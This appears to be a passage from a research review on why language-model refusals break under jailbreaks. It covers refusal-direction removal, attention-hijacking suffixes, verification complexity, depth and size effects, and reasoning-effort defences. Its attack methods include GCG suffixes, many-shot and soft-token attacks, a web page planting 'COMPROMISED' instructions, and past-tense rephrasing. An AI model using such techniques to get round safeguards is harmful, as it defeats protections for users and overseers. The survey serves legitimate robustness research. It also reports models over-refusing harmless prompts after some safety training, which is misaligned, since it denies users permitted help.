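*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found some early evidence for this. The researchers took the average difference between a model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless requests. When they removed this "refusal direction" from the model's vectors, the model stopped refusing, and when they added the direction, the model refused even to list the health benefits of yoga. They also ran 128 harmful requests through a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, with no suffix, a random suffix and an adversarial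 suffix. Only the adversarial suffix removed most of the signal along the refusal direction. With that suffix, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the signal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The random suffix makes this a better comparison than the one in *Logicbreaks*, but the attention result is still a correlation from one model and one suffix.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, found the same pattern in four models and several kinds of attack. In Gemma 2 9B, an unoptimised suffix reduced the typical attention on the harmful request to about 80 per cent of its normal level, and an optimised one reduced it to about 30 per cent. Sharpening the attention weights, so that the highest-scoring tokens receive a larger share, made the attacks less successful. The paper offers two explanations. The model may concentrate on the harmful request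 and refuse it, or it may concentrate on the surrounding text and miss what the attacker wanted. Only the first would confirm that the attacks had worked by reducing attention to the request.

### Cutting the path from the suffix

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) reports the most detailed interventions. They studied 1,200 jailbreak suffixes, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. Each suffix was optimised on one harmful request, but most also worked on some other requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 per cent of them. They traced the effect to the few formatting tokens that chat software inserts between the user's message and the model's answer. When they blocked these tokens from attending to the suffix, nearly every attack failed. Blocking other paths from the suffix stopped attacks only occasionally.

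In the reverse experiment, they copied the attention outputs at the formatting tokens from a successful attack into a failed one on the same request, and in most cases the failed attack then succeeded. Together, the two experiments show that this path is necessary for nearly all the attacks they studied and usually sufficient.

A third finding, which is only a correlation, is that suffixes worked on more requests the more they dominated the attention output at the last formatting token (rank correlation 0.55). Optimised suffixes dominated this output at least 1.5 times as strongly as the other suffixes tested, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful request contributed almost nothing.

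These results support an explanation based on attention, but the request's loss of attention may not be what does the damage. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested a defence that finds the strongest 1 per cent of the contributions from the user's message to the formatting tokens and reduces them to a tenth of their size. It cut attack success from 60 per cent to 9 per cent on Gemma 2, 16 per cent on Qwen 2.5 and 24 per cent on Llama 3.1, and lowered scores on two general benchmarks by about 2 points at most. The defence acts after softmax, so it does not return any attention weight to the request. Attack success still falls, which suggests that the suffix's own contributions to the formatting tokens matter as well as the attention it takes from the request. The one-layer network is also vulnerable in both ways.

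Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, intervened on a larger part of a network. They searched Llama 2 7B for a circuit, which is a small set of connections that reproduces a behaviour by itself. The behaviour here was agreeing to a harmful request that had an adversarial suffix. They removed the circuit, 5 per cent of the connections, while the model chose its first token, and then let the full model continue. On one set of attacks, the model refused 80 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent when it started from a random token. On attacks about hacking and theft, the figures were 48 and 28 per cent.

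This shows that the circuit contributes to the attacks' success, but not that it is specific to them. Mehrbod and colleagues did not check whether ordinary tasks also need the circuit, and without it the model almost always began with the same output. In their visualizations of attention, which involved no intervention, the most important parts of the circuit attended to the system prompt, the request and the suffix at once. This does not look like a simple loss of attention to the request.

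### When the model still registers the harm

Later experiments make fact amnesia a less convincing general explanation. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) compared attention heads in Llama 2 and Llama 3 when the models refused requests and when attacks made them comply with the same requests. Some heads, mostly in the first few layers, stopped contributing to refusal under attack. Others, in the middle layers, continued to signal harm even as the model complied. The model had therefore registered the trigger but still did not refuse, which is closer to rule suppression.

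Yin and colleagues then pushed the outputs of eight heads in the first group against the refusal direction. This made Llama 3 comply with 95 per cent of the harmful requests, none of which it had answered before. The same push on 21 random heads made it comply with only 4 per cent. They conclude that this is enough to prevent refusal, but do not claim that real attacks always work this way.

They also traced the heads' outputs back to individual tokens. The tokens of the harmful request contributed about equally to both groups of heads, but the attacker's added text contributed negatively to the first group and positively to the second. Negative here means below the average for harmless prompts, so the added text does not necessarily subtract the conclusion "refuse". Still, this is the closest parallel in a large model to the row that cancels a rule's conclusion in the one-layer network.

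The strongest evidence against a simple loss of attention comes from Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They wrapped harmful requests in handwritten jailbreaks, such as role-play instructions, and gave them to three models. The wrappers drew attention away from the request by the same amount whether the model complied or refused. This does not contradict Hu and colleagues, who compared weaker and stronger versions of an attack. A stronger attack may draw more attention away from the request and also succeed more often, without the lost attention causing the success.

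Gautam and colleagues also intervened on individual heads. Moderate changes to a head's attention or output had weak and inconsistent effects, even in heads that mattered. Removing selected heads entirely made the models comply with fewer harmful requests and left their answers to harmless ones almost unchanged. Particular heads therefore affect whether a jailbreak works, but the overall share of attention on the request does not predict the outcome.

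This kind of failure also occurs without softmax attention. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model that has no attention and updates a running summary as it reads each token. One handwritten style of attack succeeded against it 98 per cent of the time. They also took the refusal direction from a transformer and rotated it to fit Falcon-Mamba's internal vectors. Removing the rotated direction made Falcon-Mamba comply with requests it would otherwise have refused, while removing a random direction had a much smaller effect.

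Transformers and state-space models can therefore represent refusal in much the same way, and both can lose it under attack. Later text could still displace earlier information in a state-space model, because its running summary has a fixed size. But an explanation of broken refusals that depends on softmax attention cannot apply to both designs, because state-space models don't use it.

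## Checking that no input breaks a rule

A rule is checkable only if someone can show that no input makes the model break it. A more expressive network can represent more functions, which makes it harder to prove that the function it computes has no rare and harmful exception to the rule.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the simplest form of the question. Given a transformer T that answers 0 or 1 in a single pass, is there any input w with T(w) = 1? If 1 stands for a violation, the model keeps the rule exactly when there is no such input. Rules with conditions fit the same form. For the office assistant, the question is whether any request to send a legal department file to an outside address gets the answer "send". Theorists call this the satisfiability problem, or the emptiness problem, since it amounts to checking whether the set of violating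 inputs is empty.

### Attention and precision

Some versions of the problem are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm, however long it runs, gives the right answer for every transformer. The decidable versions differ in difficulty. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and NEXPTIME allows exponential time for the check. EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class.

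*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) settled the question for unique hard attention, and *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved a result for softmax.

| Attention | Precision | Input length | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Fixed or exact | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
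| Average hard | Exact or logarithmic | Unlimited | Undecidable | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Softmax, two layers | Exact | Unlimited | Undecidable | Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues |
| Softmax or average hard, with repeating position codes | Fixed | Unlimited | In NEXPTIME | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Average hard | Exact or logarithmic | At most n tokens | NP-complete, measured against n | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |

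Real models store each number in a fixed number of bits, so the result for softmax at fixed precision describes them best. This limit means a network cannot distinguish some very long inputs from shorter ones. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange used this to prove that if any input causes a violation, then so does one whose length is at most exponential in a polynomial of the network's size. The search is therefore finite, but it would take far too long to be practical for a model with thousands of dimensions.

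### Turning an equation into a network

The undecidability proof for softmax relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a method for deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no such method exists. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues showed how to turn any such equation into a transformer that breaks the rule exactly when its input encodes a solution.

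Take the equation x² − 2y² = 7, where x is the number of a's in the input and y is the number of b's. The input is a string of a's and b's followed by one end marker, and N is the number of tokens, including the marker.

1. The first attention layer gives every token the same weight, 1/N. By averaging a 1 for each a and a 0 for every other token, it computes x/N. It computes y/N in the same way, and the single end marker gives 1/N.
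2. The feedforward part keeps the value x/N at each a and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. The second attention layer averages again. Since x of the N positions now hold x/N, the result is x²/N². The same steps produce y²/N² and 1/N².
3. The last feedforward part combines these values into (x² − 2y² − 7)/N² and outputs a violation if the result is zero.

For the input "aaab", N is 5 and the result is 9/25 − 2/25 − 7/25 = 0, so this input breaks the rule. If the 7 in the equation were a 3, no input would break it, but proving this takes some number theory. When divided by 8, x² would have to leave a remainder of 3 or 5, but a square can only leave 0, 1 or 4. An algorithm that could verify every transformer could also decide whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, which no algorithm can do. A transformer needs only two layers to encode any of these equations, because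 extra unknowns can turn any polynomial equation into a system of quadratic ones.

A single pass through this network gives the answer for any particular input, but verifying the network is hard because the check must cover infinitely many inputs. A network can therefore be hard to verify even if it is low in the circuit hierarchy. However, the construction needs more precision as the input grows, because with a fixed number of bits 1/N eventually rounds to zero.

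### Violations that only enormous inputs cause

A transformer with unique hard attention can compute only functions in AC0, but verifying that it never breaks a rule can still take enormous computational resources, because the shortest input that makes even a small network break the rule can be very long.

Suppose a network outputs a violation only if the input lists the binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111. At each separator, the network attends to the previous separator and checks that the number has increased by one. For n-bit numbers, the network's size only needs to be polynomial in n, but any input that triggers a violation must contain 2ⁿ numbers.

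Bergsträßer and colleagues then used these numbers to label the cells of a grid. Attention can find the most recent cell with the same label, which is the cell directly above. The network can therefore check that each row follows correctly from the last, and each row can hold a 2ⁿ-bit number that counts up from the one before. The shortest violating input then has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. For n = 10 this is about 10³⁰⁸, so no test could include it.

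The same construction shows that deciding whether two such transformers accept the same inputs is EXPSPACE-complete. An operator who updates a model therefore has no efficient general way to prove that its behaviour is unchanged. The proof relies on attention that selects the most recent of several tied positions. If every layer that attends to earlier positions selects the earliest tied position instead, the complexity of the emptiness problem drops to NEXPTIME.

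### Prompts as programs

Checking whether a transformer breaks a rule on one given prompt is easy if it answers in a single pass, because the pass always ends. With unbounded chain of thought, even this check is undecidable, because the transformer can simulate any Turing machine.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs one fixed transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes, whose cells each hold 0 or 1. Each instruction moves along a tape, writes a bit, jumps to another instruction if the current cell holds a given bit, or halts the program. The transformer needs only 23 different tokens. As in the earlier simulation of Turing machines, it writes out each step, and it gives the answer after the program halts.

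Consider a program with three instructions:

- Instruction 0: write 1 on tape A.
- Instruction 1: if the current cell of tape A holds 1, go to instruction 0.
- Instruction 2: halt.

This program runs forever, so the transformer never gives an answer. If instruction 0 writes a 0 instead, the program halts after one round. These two cases are easy to tell apart, but Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. We can change any program so that it gives a forbidden answer whenever it halts. The transformer then gives that answer exactly when the original program halts, so no algorithm can decide for every prompt whether the transformer will break the rule.

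The weights of this transformer work as an interpreter, and the prompt determines what it computes, so inspecting the weights alone cannot show what it will do. The construction is also fairly efficient, because the transformer writes at most about t log t tokens to carry out a computation that takes a Turing machine t steps.

Trained models can act as interpreters too. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) presents a system prompt that makes Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a universal machine, which can run any program. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) reports the same for a Llama 4 model and a machine with 1,857 rules. In both cases the text serves as the machine's memory, so the model has to keep generating for as long as the program runs. These results show what the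 models can do under a carefully designed prompt, not that ordinary prompts lead to behaviour that is hard to predict.

Access to tools has a similar effect, even if the model itself computes very little. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that asks a computer to run a harmless program, waits for it to finish and then asks the computer to run a dangerous one. The agent makes the second request if and only if the first program halts, so predicting whether it will do so means solving the halting problem.

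### Finite prompts

In practice, every model has a maximum prompt length, and operators can limit how much it writes. Brute force then settles the question, because a computer can run the model on every possible prompt. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of 100-token inputs is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

A computer that had tested a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵ of them.

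Limiting the prompt isn't enough if the run can go on forever. Franco and Gershenson proved that, for some agents, a correct list of unsafe inputs exists for every maximum length, but no algorithm can produce all these lists. If the context, the numbers and the running time all have limits, the problem becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

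Probably no general method for ruling out violations is much better than brute force. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study models that must not reveal a secret, using prompts and answers of limited length. They start from a logical formula such as "(p or q or not r) and (not p or r or s)" and construct a model that reveals its secret exactly when the prompt assigns truth values that make the formula true. Deciding whether such values exist is 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, so deciding whether some prompt extracts the secret is NP-complete too. The circuit that evaluates the formula has only two levels of threshold gates, so even a shallow computation can be hard to verify.

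An attacker who finds a prompt that makes the model break a rule can confirm the violation by running the model once. Proving that no such prompt exists is co-NP-complete. Unless NP equals co-NP, some safe models have no short, quickly checkable proof that they are safe.

In the worst case, however, this hardness also protects the model, because the attacker has to solve an NP-complete problem to find the prompt. Real models seem to be much easier targets. When Feng and Stiller trained language models to memorise secrets and refuse to reveal them, an automated search extracted on average 18 per cent of the secrets within 16 queries and 49 per cent within 256. The search received a score for partial matches with the secret, an advantage most attackers lack. Even so, a proof that finding a violation is hard in the worst case offers little protection to a particular model.

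### What researchers have certified

Worst-case results leave room for proofs about simpler networks. Feng and Stiller found an efficient method for a transformer with one attention head that reads the whole input and chooses between two outputs. If the final token is fixed, the network's score has the form

β + A/B

where β is a constant. A and B are sums with one term for each token, and B is always positive. If a positive score means a violation, one occurs exactly when A + βB is positive. This is also a sum with one term per token, so the most dangerous input simply has the most dangerous token at each position. For 100 positions and 50,000 possible tokens, a computer has to evaluate 5 million terms instead of 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs.

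The method still works if earlier layers let each token attend only to a few neighbours. But two layers that each attend to the whole input are enough to make certification co-NP-complete, even with one head per layer, because the tokens' contributions then depend on one another. Large language models have dozens of such layers. Existing methods for verifying larger transformers avoid this problem by being incomplete, as Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange note, so they may fail to certify a safe model. Bergsträßer and colleagues consider practical verification of transformers still largely out of reach.

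The other option is to restrict the inputs and test them all. Feng and Stiller did this for 48 combinations of a secret and a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B. They wrote eight options for each of four parts of a prompt, such as the role and the request, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 prompts per secret. At least one prompt extracted the secret in 30 combinations, and none did in the other 18.

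Ordinary testing would often have made a leaking combination look safe. On average, a random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak in 41 per cent of the 30 leaking combinations. If only one of the 4,096 prompts causes a leak, a tester has to try 3,892 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

Even the complete test rules out leaks only for the prompts tested, under the conditions in which they were run. When the experimenters processed the same prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, one of the 18 apparently safe combinations leaked its secret. A separate search using other prompts also extracted that secret.

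Enforcing a rule outside the model is often easier than proving that the model follows it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a filter that reads each output before anyone receives it. If the model can produce any text, a filter can block all forbidden outputs and no others exactly when an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. An algorithm can check for banned phrases, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it would do harm. The operator can instead monitor a program as it runs and block any action on a list of harmful ones.

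The office assistant's operator could likewise have the email software block every attempt to send a legal department file to an outside address, whatever the prompt made the model do. But the assistant could still paraphrase the file in an email that the software allows. Recognising a paraphrase requires judging meaning, which a filter may get wrong. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on how often such errors occur, so an imperfect filter may still work well in ordinary use.

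## Attacks on a model stopped at shallower layers

A deeper network can apply longer chains of rules in one pass, but the theorems do not establish whether extra layers make a rule easier or harder to break. Comparing a shallow model with a deep one doesn't settle this, because the two usually also differ in width and training. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, came closer to isolating depth by attacking the same models when stopped after 15, 18 and 21 layers and when run through all 32.

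### How a model can stop early

Normally, only the last layer's vector goes to the output step, which predicts the next token. Vectors from earlier layers are in a form that suits the next layer, so the output step would predict poorly from them. An early exit is a small module that converts an intermediate vector into a form the output step can use. Engineers add early exits to save time. With *Balcony*, the method used in this experiment, Jamialahmadi, Kavehzadeh and colleagues (2025) made Llama 3 8B generate text 1.9 times as fast by using about half of its layers.

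Balcony leaves the original weights unchanged. Each exit module consists of one extra transformer layer and a normalization step, so the exit after layer 15 has 16 layers in all. The extra layer starts as a copy of the model's last layer. Training then moves the exit's next-token probabilities closer to the full model's at every position in about 31.5 billion tokens of textbook-style text.

### Success rates at four depths

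Najmuldeen and Mousavi added exits to Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They took 50 harmful requests from each of two standard collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. At each exit they ran 150 steps of GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an automated search for adversarial suffixes that uses the model's weights. An automated judge decided whether the answer fulfilled the request. They also tested every exit on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives percentages, with the multiple-choice scores averaged over the six benchmarks.

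| | Layer 15 | Layer 18 | Layer 21 | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, attack success on HarmBench | 4 | 12 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3, attack success on AdvBench | 2 | 0 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3, ordinary tasks | 49 | 58 | 62 | 71 |
| Llama 2, ordinary tasks | 56 | 59 | 61 | 64 |

Attacks on Llama 2 succeeded far more often, and their success rate depended much less on depth. It rose from 36 per cent at layer 15 to 44 per cent for the full model on HarmBench, and from 46 to 54 per cent on AdvBench.

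These percentages come from small samples. Four per cent of 50 requests is two, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 13 per cent. Across both collections, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded on 3, 6, 12 and 28 of 100 requests as depth increased. The gap between 3 and 28 is too large to be chance, but the smaller steps between neighbouring exits are uncertain. For Llama 2, the rise from 41 to 49 of 100 could easily be chance.

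The search also went better at deeper exits. Its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the intended opening phrase, was lowest for the full network and highest at layer 15 in both models. In Llama 2, the losses at the four exits were close together after about 50 steps. In Llama 3, the final loss at layer 15 was about three times that of the full model. For example, if the average loss per token were 0.3 for the full model and 0.9 at layer 15, a typical token of the phrase would have a probability of 74 per cent and 41 per cent respectively. The search ran for only 150 steps, so a longer one might narrow this gap.

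### What the shallow exits had lost

The lower attack success at shallow exits may reflect lost ability rather than greater safety, because an attack counts as successful only if the model writes a usable harmful answer, and the shallow exits were worse at writing usable answers of any kind. Llama 3, the model that became much harder to attack, lost 22 points on ordinary tasks when it stopped at layer 15, while Llama 2 lost only 8. On MMLU, an exam with four options per question, Llama 3 scored 31 per cent at layer 15, where guessing would give 25.

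But lost ability does not fully explain these results. At layer 18, Llama 3 scored 61 per cent on the same exam, almost the same as the full model, yet attacks succeeded on only 6 of 100 requests. Llama 2 and Llama 3 also had nearly the same average score on ordinary tasks at that layer, but HarmBench attacks succeeded at least three times as often on Llama 2.

For Llama 3, Najmuldeen and Mousavi link the robustness of shallow exits to how little ability has formed by that depth, and doubt that a separate safety mechanism is at work. But they also argue that a low attack success rate is not just a sign of a broken model, because the exits still do reasonably well on ordinary tasks, and that lost ability under attack cannot explain the gains in robustness. To support this last point, they added each exit's strongest suffix to ordinary questions. Scores mostly changed little, although the full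 Llama 2 fell from 74 to 57 per cent on one set of science questions. This shows that the suffixes do little general damage, but the shallow exits were already weaker without a suffix, so limited ability could still explain their robustness. Najmuldeen and Mousavi describe their findings as associations and do not claim a cause.

The exits were trained to imitate the full model on textbook-style text, which makes differences in their resistance to attacks harder to interpret. An exit that imitated the full model perfectly would give the same answers to the same attacks, so any difference in attack success rates between exits reflects imperfect imitation. The exits would not learn from such text how the full model reacts to a harmful request followed by gibberish, and a poor copy may assign a low probability to any particular phrase, harmful or not. A useful control would be to search for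 suffixes that force the exits to produce a harmless sentence, because if the shallow exits also resisted these, their resistance would have little to do with safety.

Najmuldeen and Mousavi conclude that the contrast between Llama 2 and Llama 3 must come from how the original models were built, because they trained the exits of both models in the same way. But the same training can copy one model better than another, and the scores on ordinary tasks suggest that it did.

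It is also unclear whether the models had been trained to refuse harmful requests. The paper describes them as both "pretrained" and safety-aligned. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the full models scored 69.1 and 73.4 per cent, almost the same as the 69.1 and 73.6 that Jamialahmadi and colleagues report for the base models. This suggests that they were base models, without training in conversation or refusal. The experiment did not measure how often the models answered the harmful requests without a suffix, which would have helped to settle this. If the models had never learned to refuse, the success rates show how easily a search can make a model produce harmful text, rather than how reliably a model follows a rule.

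A shortage of layers does not seem to explain these results. If these models gave harmful answers because they lacked the depth to apply a rule, stopping them early should have made the problem worse.

### Larger models

Studies of model size also need to separate robustness from ability. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models to sort texts into two categories, such as spam and ordinary email. They attacked only the examples that a model had classified correctly, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes would not count as successful attacks.

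Across Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, the effect of size on robustness depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG's success rate fell from almost 100 per cent on the smallest model to under 20 per cent on the largest. On spam, it was higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million. Size made no difference to robustness on the task of judging whether the first word of a prompt was longer than the second, a rule that takes very little computation. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) quotes an early version of the paper, which concluded that larger models were modestly but unreliably more robust without defence training. The later version concludes only that they are not consistently more robust.

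Model size mattered more once Howe and colleagues trained the models on attacked examples. On several tasks, five rounds of this training cut the attack success rate from over 90 per cent to under 20 per cent. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. At every size tested, when a defender doubled their computation, an attacker could still keep up by less than doubling their own. The protection also depended on where the attack text appeared, and no model trained against suffixes reliably resisted hostile text at the beginning of the prompt.

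Tests on chat models, which have learned to refuse, often show a stronger effect of size. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional*, placed harmful requests inside published jailbreak prompts. The attacks succeeded 71 per cent of the time on Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, 51 per cent with 7 billion and 13 per cent with 72 billion. But the larger models also answered fewer harmful requests without the jailbreak prompts. In all twelve models tested, the prompts multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by between 6 and 18, with little difference between small and large models, so size mainly lowered the rate of harmful answers before the attack.

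Size also predicted vulnerability poorly across families. The attacks succeeded 25 per cent of the time against Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 41 per cent of the time against Mixtral, which has 47 billion. Pal ran the small models locally in compressed form and reached the large ones through online services, so even models in the same family differed in more than size. The effect of size may also depend on the kind of attack. Pal cites tests on models distilled from DeepSeek in which GCG's success rate rose with size, from about 33 per cent at 1.5 billion parameters to 55 per cent at 32 billion.

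When another language model writes the jailbreaks, the target's apparent robustness depends on the attacker's ability as well as its own. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, and found that attacks succeed much less often once the target is the more capable of the two. A large model may therefore look robust only because a weaker model attacked it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses a large public competition to break AI agents, in which more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

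### Models that repeat their layers

Larger models tend to have more layers, but also more parameters and often different training. Looped models allow a cleaner comparison across depths because they gain depth by running the same layers several times, as in the constructions for logarithmic depth. The output step can read the result after any loop, so no separate module has to imitate the full model.

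Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, attacked Ouro, a family of looped language models trained with up to four loops. They built attacks against each number of loops, using GCG with 2,000 steps and two methods that produce readable jailbreaks. They also measured how often the models answered harmful requests with no attack added. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before any additional safety training, averaged over four collections of requests.

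| | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, plain requests | 26 | 39 | 27 | 24 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, under attack | 30 | 49 | 62 | 61 |
| 2.6 billion parameters, plain requests | 41 | 22 | 30 | 28 |
| 2.6 billion parameters, under attack | 48 | 70 | 73 | 71 |

The attacks added only 4 points for the smaller model and 7 for the larger with one loop, but 35 and 43 with three. Tests on plain requests alone would not have shown this increase. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, reported that Ouro's answers to plain harmful requests became safer as the number of loops rose from one to eight.

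This is better evidence than the early exits gave that extra depth can make a model easier to attack, because the models could produce harmful answers even with one loop. They did so for at least a quarter of the plain requests. Ability may still play a part, since Ouro's accuracy on an ordinary benchmark rose from 40 per cent with one loop to 67 per cent with four, and a more capable model may also be better at following a complicated jailbreak.

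However, training can reverse the pattern. SafeBridge, a method from Wang and colleagues, gives loops two to four a few adjustable parameters of their own and trains the model to avoid unsafe answers at each of those loops. In the smaller model, attack success fell to 12, 1, 1 and 4 per cent after one, two, three and four loops respectively, so the model was now most vulnerable when stopped after one loop. The four-loop version refused 6 per cent of a set of harmless prompts, down from 10 per cent, so it had not become safe merely by refusing more prompts of every kind. SafeBridge left the number of loops unchanged and added only about 0.02 per cent more parameters.

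When a common form of training that rewards preferred answers was applied only at the fourth loop, the smaller model was most robust when stopped after two loops. Attacks succeeded 3 per cent of the time at that depth, compared with 35 per cent after four loops. But after two loops the model also refused 63 per cent of the harmless prompts, so a low attack success rate at one depth can come from a general tendency to refuse.

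Varying the number of loops would give an operator little protection, because attacks built for one depth also work at others. In the larger model, after the same preference training, attacks built for two loops succeeded 66 per cent of the time at three loops, slightly more often than attacks built for three.

One theorem links depth to fragility, though for a much simpler task. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning with Task Diversity* (Gatmiry, 2024) studies transformers that learn to fit a linear relationship from examples in the prompt. In this setting, adding layers makes ordinary networks more expressive but less robust. A change in the data distribution on the order of e^(−L) is enough to disrupt a network of L layers. Ignoring constants, that is about 10⁻⁷ for 15 layers and 10⁻¹⁴ for 32. Looped transformers have similar expressive power and are provably robust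 under mild assumptions. However, the theorem is about shifts in numerical data, and the attacks on Ouro show that looping alone does not protect a language model from jailbreaks.

Repeated hidden computation also seems less robust than written steps. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that reason in a few internal vectors with models that write out a chain of thought. Across eight models and six benchmarks, adversarial changes to the input generally did more damage to the models that reasoned internally, especially when the attacker had access to the weights.

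## More reasoning time against attacks on explicit rules

When a model writes out its reasoning, its number of layers no longer limits how long a chain of rules it can follow. If attacks succeed because a single pass allows too little computation, more written reasoning should make them fail. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that produce a hidden chain of thought before they answer.

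The researchers varied the reasoning effort, the amount of chain of thought they requested from the models. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect. Adversarial training, the usual defence, requires developers to guess what attackers will do, and it often makes a model worse at ordinary tasks. Increasing reasoning effort does not require that guess, and it generally improves performance on ordinary tasks.

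### Tasks with one right answer

Most of the tasks were artificial, so that nobody could dispute whether the model had broken a rule. In the arithmetic tasks, the prompt told the model to ignore all text between two markers and solve the problem that followed, such as 72 × 77. The attacker could write anything between the markers except the closing marker. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply it by 7. Other problems were sums of two numbers or came from MATH, a collection of harder mathematics questions.

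The attackers had several methods, and the experimenters varied the resources behind each:

- A many-shot attack fills the marked block with examples in which a model has already given the attacker's answer. Its strength is the number of tokens.
- An automated attacker, itself a small reasoning model, reads about each failure and tries again, up to 25 times.
- A soft-token attack replaces words with arbitrary vectors, which a program optimises using the model's weights. No ordinary user could do this, but it resembles the attacks on the one-layer network.

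In a separate browsing task, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions to print the word "COMPROMISED". Here the attacker's resource was the number of planted instructions.

Stronger attacks usually succeeded more often at a given amount of reasoning. But on most of these tasks, the success rate of an attack of any fixed strength approached zero as the model reasoned for longer. On the browsing task, it reached zero in most settings. When the model read a sequence of pages and only the last was hostile, raising the number of planted instructions from 1 to 256 made little difference.

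Soft tokens, which are optimised vectors, were the hardest attack to resist. More reasoning helped on nearly all tasks when the attack used a single vector of unrestricted length, but attacks with several such vectors succeeded almost every time. The vectors had grown to more than 1,000 times the length of an ordinary token's vector. When the experimenters capped the length, more reasoning helped again, though attacks with enough capped vectors still worked well at the levels of reasoning effort tested.

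An attack with a measured success rate of zero may still work occasionally. Even 300 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of 1 per cent.

### Human testers

Forty human testers tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's policies on erotic, illegal, extremist and self-harm content. They did not know which of five effort levels the model was using. They produced 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

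| Effort level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred prompts that succeeded (%) | 36 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

The highest effort level roughly doubled the testers' work, but they still succeeded about once in 23 attempts. With 20 successes per level, each average has a standard error of about a quarter of its size if attempts are independent, so the differences among levels 2, 3 and 4 could easily be due to chance.

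The transfer test probably exaggerates the benefit of effort. The 80 prompts tried at level 1 had all succeeded at a higher level, while the 80 tried at level 5 had all succeeded at a lower one. If higher effort makes a model harder to break, the prompts tried at level 1 were stronger.

### Ambiguous rules

More reasoning did little to stop the attacker when it could exploit an unclear rule. The experimenters gave the automated attacker a harmful request and let it ask for the same information in any way. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort. Early on, it usually removed the harmful intent from the request, after which OpenAI's policies might allow an answer.

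A change of tense can have a similar effect. The model refused to explain how to plagiarise academic work without getting caught, but when asked how people had done so in the past, it gave a general account of common kinds of plagiarism, which the automated grader counted as a violation. Many-shot attacks succeeded up to 25 per cent of the time on past-tense requests, compared with less than 5 per cent on the original requests.

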